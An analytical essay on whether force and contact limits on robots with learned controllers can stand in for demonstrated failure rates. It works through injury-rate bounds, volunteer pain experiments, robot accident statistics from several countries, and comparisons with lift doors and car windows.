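A robot may need only a few newtons to turn the knob on a stove, and the burner then releases perhaps 2,000 joules per second until somebody turns it off. If the learned controller leaves the burner on or puts a plastic bowl on it, the harm does not depend on the force of the robot's movements, so a contact filter would allow all of them.

Contact limits also do not bound the harm from a robot that hands someone the wrong medicine, since it can do so gently, at a safe speed and with a well-padded hand. The success rates that robotics researchers usually report are directly relevant here, because failing the task causes the harm. A robot that hands over medicine four times a day and gets it right 99% of the time makes a mistake every 25 days on average.

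Changes to the surroundings can limit some of these harms. A stove can switch itself off when a pan overheats or a timer runs out. A locked dispenser can release one dose at a time, so that the robot never has enough medicine within reach to cause a large overdose. Like a contact limit, these measures work whatever the controller does.

The limits do not prevent harm that occurs because the robot fails to act. A patient who needs insulin can be harmed if the robot never brings it, and stopping the robot makes that more likely. A dispenser that limits the dose also cannot detect whether the robot gave it to the right person.

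The developer has to show that these mistakes have a low probability, but testing for them is easier than testing for collisions because nobody has to get hurt. A robot can hand dummy packets to testers. By the 3/n rule, 30,000 correct deliveries in a row would show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 goes wrong. At one delivery every 30 seconds, that takes 250 hours of robot time. The result would hold only under similar conditions and until the next retraining.

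An independent check can reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose the robot picks the wrong packet once in 1,000 deliveries, and a barcode scanner that compares the packet with the patient's wristband misses one wrong packet in 1,000. If the two errors are independent, a patient receives the wrong packet once in a million deliveries. Like a speed monitor, the scanner has a task simple enough for an engineer to specify and test completely.

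A robot that tidies a kitchen might leave bleach where a child can reach it, or put a dishcloth down beside a lit burner. Few household tasks involve anything as easy to check as a barcode, and nobody can list all such mistakes in advance and build a separate check for each. For many of these mistakes, people would therefore have to rely on the learned controller to make them rarely.

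## Can a limit on harm replace a failure rate?

The argument for using contact limits instead of a failure-rate target has three steps:

1. Every contact between the robot and a person stays within the contact limits.
2. Contact within the limits does not seriously injure anybody.
3. So the learned controller's error rate does not matter for serious injury.

The German accident insurers (DGUV) justify the limits in a similar way. They reason that nobody can rule out collisions when people and robots work together, so the strain from a collision has to stay low and tolerable. But they also let the permitted severity depend partly on the risk of a collision in each application, so frequency still matters.

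The conclusion also doesn't follow from the two premises unless contact is the only way a robot can seriously injure someone. A robot that gently hands a patient the wrong medicine could seriously injure them while satisfying both premises. If true, the premises show at most that the error rate doesn't matter for serious injury from contact, which would still be very useful.

### Whether every contact stays within the limits

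The safety functions that enforce the limits can fail, and a person can swing an arm into the robot hard enough to exceed a limit. Accident records also suggest that people often get hurt when the robot is not working normally.

Umbreit (2021) reports in *Industrierobotik* that more than three quarters of accidents at German industrial robot installations between 2010 and 2018 happened while someone was clearing a fault. Lee, Shin and Lim (2021) report in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* that 43% of Korean robot accidents happened during maintenance and 46% during operation. Even the accidents during operation involved abnormal work, such as removing a foreign object without properly stopping the robot.

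Eurogip's *Prévention dans le domaine de la robotique collaborative à l'international*, a French review from about 2017, explains that maintenance usually requires a mode in which some protective devices do not fully work. A robot that relies on force and speed monitoring therefore stays within its limits only if the monitoring stays on while people clear faults.

The controller's error rate affects how often people have to reach into the robot's workspace. A robot that attempts a task every 30 seconds and succeeds 99% of the time fails 1.2 times an hour, and some of those failures leave a jammed or dropped part that a worker has to remove.

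### Whether contact within the limits can seriously injure someone

In what follows, a serious injury means a fracture, a deep cut or anything worse. Fraunhofer IFF's *Biomechanical Thresholds from Other Applications (KAN Study)* describes two categories, one for reversible injuries and one for irreversible injuries and death. That division is too coarse here, because a bruise and a broken finger that heals would both be reversible.

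For blunt contact with a healthy adult, the second premise is probably true, because the limits are far below the forces that break bones. For example, the limit for the face is 65 N, and the upper jaw breaks at about 660 N. The premise is false for sharp tools, and doubtful for frail people and for anyone a push could knock off a ladder.

Eurogip also reports that Britain's Health and Safety Executive objected to the pain experiment behind the pressure limits because it set thresholds for a single contact without considering how often contacts occur, and because the volunteers stayed still. Repetition probably matters more for bruises than for fractures. In Mainz, none of the 16 bruises appeared until a spot had been pressed more than once. If repeated contact makes injury more likely, the risk of each contact rises with the number of contacts, which the controller influences.

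### Adding up the remaining risk

The rate of serious injuries per hour, R, has an upper bound made up of three parts:

R ≤ c·s + λ + u

Here c is the number of contacts per hour, s is the probability that a contact within the limits causes a serious injury, λ is the rate of dangerous failures of the limiting function, and u is the rate of serious harms that the limits do not cover. The sum is an upper bound because it counts every dangerous failure as a serious injury.

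Suppose the arm at the bench touches the worker once every 100 hours, or about 20 times in a working year, so c is 0.01. Let λ be 10⁻⁶, the upper end of performance level d. In the Magdeburg experiment, Behrens and colleagues made about 29,000 observations without an injury, so by the 3/n rule s is at most about 3/29,000, or 10⁻⁴.

R ≤ 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁶ + u = 2 × 10⁻⁶ + u

Without u, this allows at most one serious injury in 500,000 hours, or 250 years of single-shift work. To demonstrate the same rate directly, a manufacturer would need about 1.5 million hours without a serious injury.

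But this value of s is optimistic. Each observation is a maximum force or a peak pressure, so one press with the small probe could count twice. If every load did, there were only 14,500 loads and the bound on s doubles. The observations also came from only 112 people, and someone who injures easily would do so in test after test. If each person counts as one observation, the absence of injuries rules out only values of s above about 2.7%. The team also excluded candidates with medical conditions that could have caused complications.

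A more serious problem is that most of the loads were well below the standard's limits, because the volunteers stopped at the first sign of pain. Blunt impacts to the abdomen began to hurt at 65 N on average, while the standard allows 220 N. Only 20 people took that test, and according to the team's fitted curve, about one man in 70 would have gone as far as 220 N. The experiment therefore probably provides no direct evidence about an abdominal impact at the permitted force.

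On the other hand, the volunteers did not have even slight injuries, and serious injuries should be much rarer than slight ones, so the true value of s for blunt contact with healthy adults may be far below 10⁻⁴. Showing by experiment that it is below one in a million would take three million contacts, which no ethics committee would approve. An engineer who wants to use such a low value has to justify it from the forces that break bones rather than from a count of harmless contacts.

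The table shows how much the result depends on c and s. All rows use λ = 10⁻⁶ and leave out u.

| Contacts | s | c·s per hour | Upper bound on R per hour | At most one serious injury per |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per 100 hours | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁶ | 990,000 hours |
| One per 100 hours | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 500,000 hours |
| One per 100 hours | 0.027 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 3,700 hours |
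| One per hour | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 500,000 hours |
| One per hour | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ | 9,900 hours |

### What still depends on the controller

Suppose a retrained controller reaches across the worker more often, and contacts rise from one per 100 hours to one per hour. If s is 10⁻⁴, the bound on serious injuries rises about 50-fold. If s is 10⁻⁶, it only doubles. So how much the controller's error rate matters depends mainly on s, the hardest of the four numbers to measure.

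The number of contacts also depends on the worker. Eurogip recommends making the robot's path as predictable as possible so that people can avoid it. It cites an American experiment where people worked best with a robot whose movements they could anticipate, even if its path was not the most direct. A learned controller that takes a slightly different route each time makes it harder for the worker to stay out of the way.

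c is easy to measure. By the 3/n rule, 300 hours without contact show that contacts occur at most once per 100 hours, and ten robots can collect those hours in 30. A developer could repeat the test after every retraining. A contact during the test might hurt, but it would probably not put anybody in hospital. Perhaps the best argument for contact limits is that they let the developer measure a common, mild event instead of waiting for a rare, severe one. The result holds only under similar conditions, and workers may be more careful during a test than they are a month later.

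This shortcut does not work for u, because the controller's mistakes can directly cause dropped parts, spilled coffee and wrong medicines. If u is 10⁻⁵ per hour, the total in the example is 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, and making the safety function ten times as reliable lowers that total by less than a tenth. Unless the designer physically removes these hazards, showing that u is at most 10⁻⁶ per hour would again take about three million hours.

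### What the accident records show

The best test of whether a limit on harm can replace a failure rate would be injury records from force-limited robots in everyday use. Several countries publish counts of robot accidents, but none of the main datasets has a separate count for these robots.

In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) searched the severe-injury reports that US employers send to the federal safety regulator. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) analysed the largest collection of robot injury claims so far. The table lists their figures alongside those from Europe and Korea.

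| Record | Period | Accidents or claims | Severity or type |
|---|---|---|---|
| US severe-injury reports (Sanders and colleagues) | 2015–2022 | 77 | Stationary robots mainly caused finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso |
| Ohio compensation claims (Suresh and colleagues) | 2001–2020 | 1,076 | 85% involved at most a week off work |
| Germany (Eurogip) | 2011–2014 | 449 | 2 deaths |
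| Austria (Eurogip) | 2011–2014 | 54 | No deaths |
| France (Eurogip) | 1997–2010 | 31 | 26% fatal |
| Korea (Lee and colleagues) | 2009–2019 | 369 | 52% caught or crushed, 36% collisions |

The rows cannot be compared with each other. The French database appears to contain mostly severe cases, since 26% were fatal, whereas the Ohio claims include many minor ones. Eurogip warns that such figures may not count the same kinds of accident and are not specific to collaborative robots. The amputations and skull fractures in the American reports suggest that the robots were working far above the contact limits or had dangerous tools, but Sanders and colleagues classify the robots only as stationary or mobile.

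Suresh and colleagues classify 75.7% of the Ohio claims as involving collaborative robots, but this figure provides almost no evidence about power and force limiting. The reviewers worked from accident descriptions of one to three sentences, and the label referred to applications such as assembly, material handling, inspection and welding. The claims go back to 2001, long before force-limited arms were common. Only 31% definitely involved a robot without a cage, and 19% involved a robot that was not powered.

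The number of claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the 20 years, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that safety standards, including the 2016 limits, may have helped. However, they could not calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers. Better fences or fewer people working near robots could also explain the decline.

The Ohio data are more informative about harms that contact limits do not cover. Contact with objects and equipment accounted for 58% of the claims and 41% of the costs. Most of the other claims came from overexertion, such as lifting robot parts, and from falls. A contact limit would not prevent these injuries, although a robot's controller also has little influence on many of them.

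Leuze Verlag's *Collaborative robots*, a trade article, mentions three known accidents with collaborative robots, all serious but not fatal, and all during installation. This would fit the pattern of people getting hurt outside normal operation. However, the article does not name a source for the three cases or say how many robots were in use. It also puts the maximum reach of collaborative robots at 60 cm, although Svarny and colleagues measured forces 89 cm from the base of a UR10e.

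Universal Robots' *Improvements in robot application safety*, a blog post from a maker of force-limited arms, gives a rate of 0.00043 accidents per industrial robot in 2020. If each robot runs 2,000 hours a year, that is about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, a tenth of the bound in the example. But the rate covers all kinds of industrial robots, many of which work behind fences, so it may be low because people are rarely within reach.

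Nobody can calculate a rate of serious injury for force-limited robots from these records without knowing which accidents involved such a robot, whether its limits were active, and how many hours people spent within its reach. NIOSH, the US occupational safety institute, complained that robot injuries had no standard classification codes, Claims Journal (2019) reported. The Ohio figures also leave out workers who never file a claim and most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves. Suresh and colleagues suggest that injury reports include the robot's model number, which would at least help identify force-limited arms.

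Better records could give a much lower upper bound on s than the volunteer data do. Suppose 50,000 force-limited arms each spend 1,000 hours a year within reach of people. One year without a serious injury would show that the rate is at most 6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. If contacts occur once per 100 hours, s could be no higher than 6 × 10⁻⁶. Most of these arms would be running fixed programs, so the record would not show how often a learned controller touches people or drops things. But it would support a low s for an arm of the same build with the same limits, whatever controller it uses.

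### Lift doors and car windows

People already use machines with similar limits every day. The European lift standard, EN 81-20, limits automatic doors to a closing force of 150 N and a kinetic energy of 10 J. The American safety standard for power windows, FMVSS 118, requires windows that close automatically to reverse before they exert 100 N on an object. These forces are close to the robot limits of 140 N for a trapped hand and 110 N for the abdomen.

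The energy limit for lift doors is much higher than any limit for robots. The 12 kg arm may carry only 0.13 J towards a trapped hand. A lift door may carry more because its edge is long and flat, and it usually hits the side of a person who can move away.

The lift standard also allows a harder blow when contact is less likely. The doors must have a detector that reopens them when someone is in the way. If the detector is not working and the lift stays in service, the energy limit drops from 10 J to 4 J.

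Limits work well for doors partly because doors move simply. A door has one path, one leading edge and a constant mass, so an engineer can find the worst contact with a few measurements that stay valid for years. A door also cannot pick up a knife or spill hot coffee, so it can do little harm that the limit doesn't cover.

Restricting a robot to a small space would make its contacts easier to test, but the robot could still pick up a knife there. What a robot can do therefore matters more than how far it can move. A robot that moves foam blocks with a padded gripper would be fairly similar to a door, even with a learned controller, but a household robot that can handle anything in the kitchen would not be.

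Power windows show that a narrow range of motion isn't enough on its own. Children have died when windows without automatic reversal closed on their necks. FMVSS 118 does not require reversal for a window that closes only while someone holds the switch, and a child can lean on a switch by accident. These deaths show that a limit has to cover every way the machine can operate and everyone it might touch. They are not evidence that 100 N is too high, since that limit did not apply to those windows. A fair comparison with robots would need an injury rate for doors and windows that meet their limits, leaving out older and faulty ones.

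### Relying on limits alone

The best case for relying on limits alone is that demonstrating a failure rate is impractical. A regulator who requires millions of hours of evidence for each version of a controller will get either no robots or unconvincing statistics, whereas an engineer can test a force limit in days.

This case is convincing for the arm at the bench if the arm handles light, blunt parts beside healthy adults and its limits also apply while people clear faults. The designer can then make u very small by choosing the right parts and gripper, and s and λ are probably already low. The controller's error rate would still affect how often the arm bumps the worker, but it would hardly affect the rate of serious injury. The case gets weaker with each sharp tool, heavy load or frail person involved.

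### Combining limits with statistics

Supporters of combining limits with statistical tests can point out that each makes up for the other's weaknesses. Tests are poor at ruling out rare, severe contacts, which a limit prevents. A limit doesn't stop a robot from bumping someone every hour or delivering the wrong packet, but a few hundred hours of testing can measure how often both happen.

Combining a limit on harm with a failure rate costs more, and small companies might struggle to repeat the tests after every update. The results can also become outdated when somebody moves a camera. The developer could partly solve both problems by having the robot record its contacts in service and withdrawing a new version if the number of contacts rises. For a robot with varied tasks, combining the two is the most defensible of the three positions, although it still leaves rare and severe mistakes that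 do not involve contact, which no affordable test would find.

### The objection that limits make robots too slow

Critics can argue that the limits protect nobody if they make robots too slow for anyone to buy. Zanella and colleagues remark that a robot could trivially avoid unsafe behaviour by staying switched off.

Slow robots can also harm people's health if people go on doing work that injures them. Universal Robots calculates from American survey data that more than five million people sought medical advice for repetitive strain injuries within three months. The company has an interest in making this point, and admits that it is hard to estimate how many of these injuries robots could have prevented.

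Some evidence suggests that close collaboration is rare. Eurogip describes a survey in Quebec in which only four of about 20 companies contacted had a working collaborative application. At the sites the researchers visited, people and robots only shared a workspace during production. But the review does not attribute this to speed limits. In Japan, manufacturers told researchers that they did not know the safety standards and procedures well.

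Designers can recover much of the lost speed with sensors that track people, but then they need a failure rate for the sensors. Suppose the 12 kg arm moves at 1.35 m/s unless a camera system detects a hand that the arm could trap. If the system misses such a hand, the two-mass model predicts a force of about 1,280 N. One miss per 10,000 hours would add at most 10⁻⁴ to the sum, 50 times the example's combined c·s and λ. To reduce this to 10⁻⁶, the designer would have to show that the system misses a hand at most once in a million hours. At 0.15 m/s, the same miss would produce about 140 N, and the designer would not need to know how often it happens.
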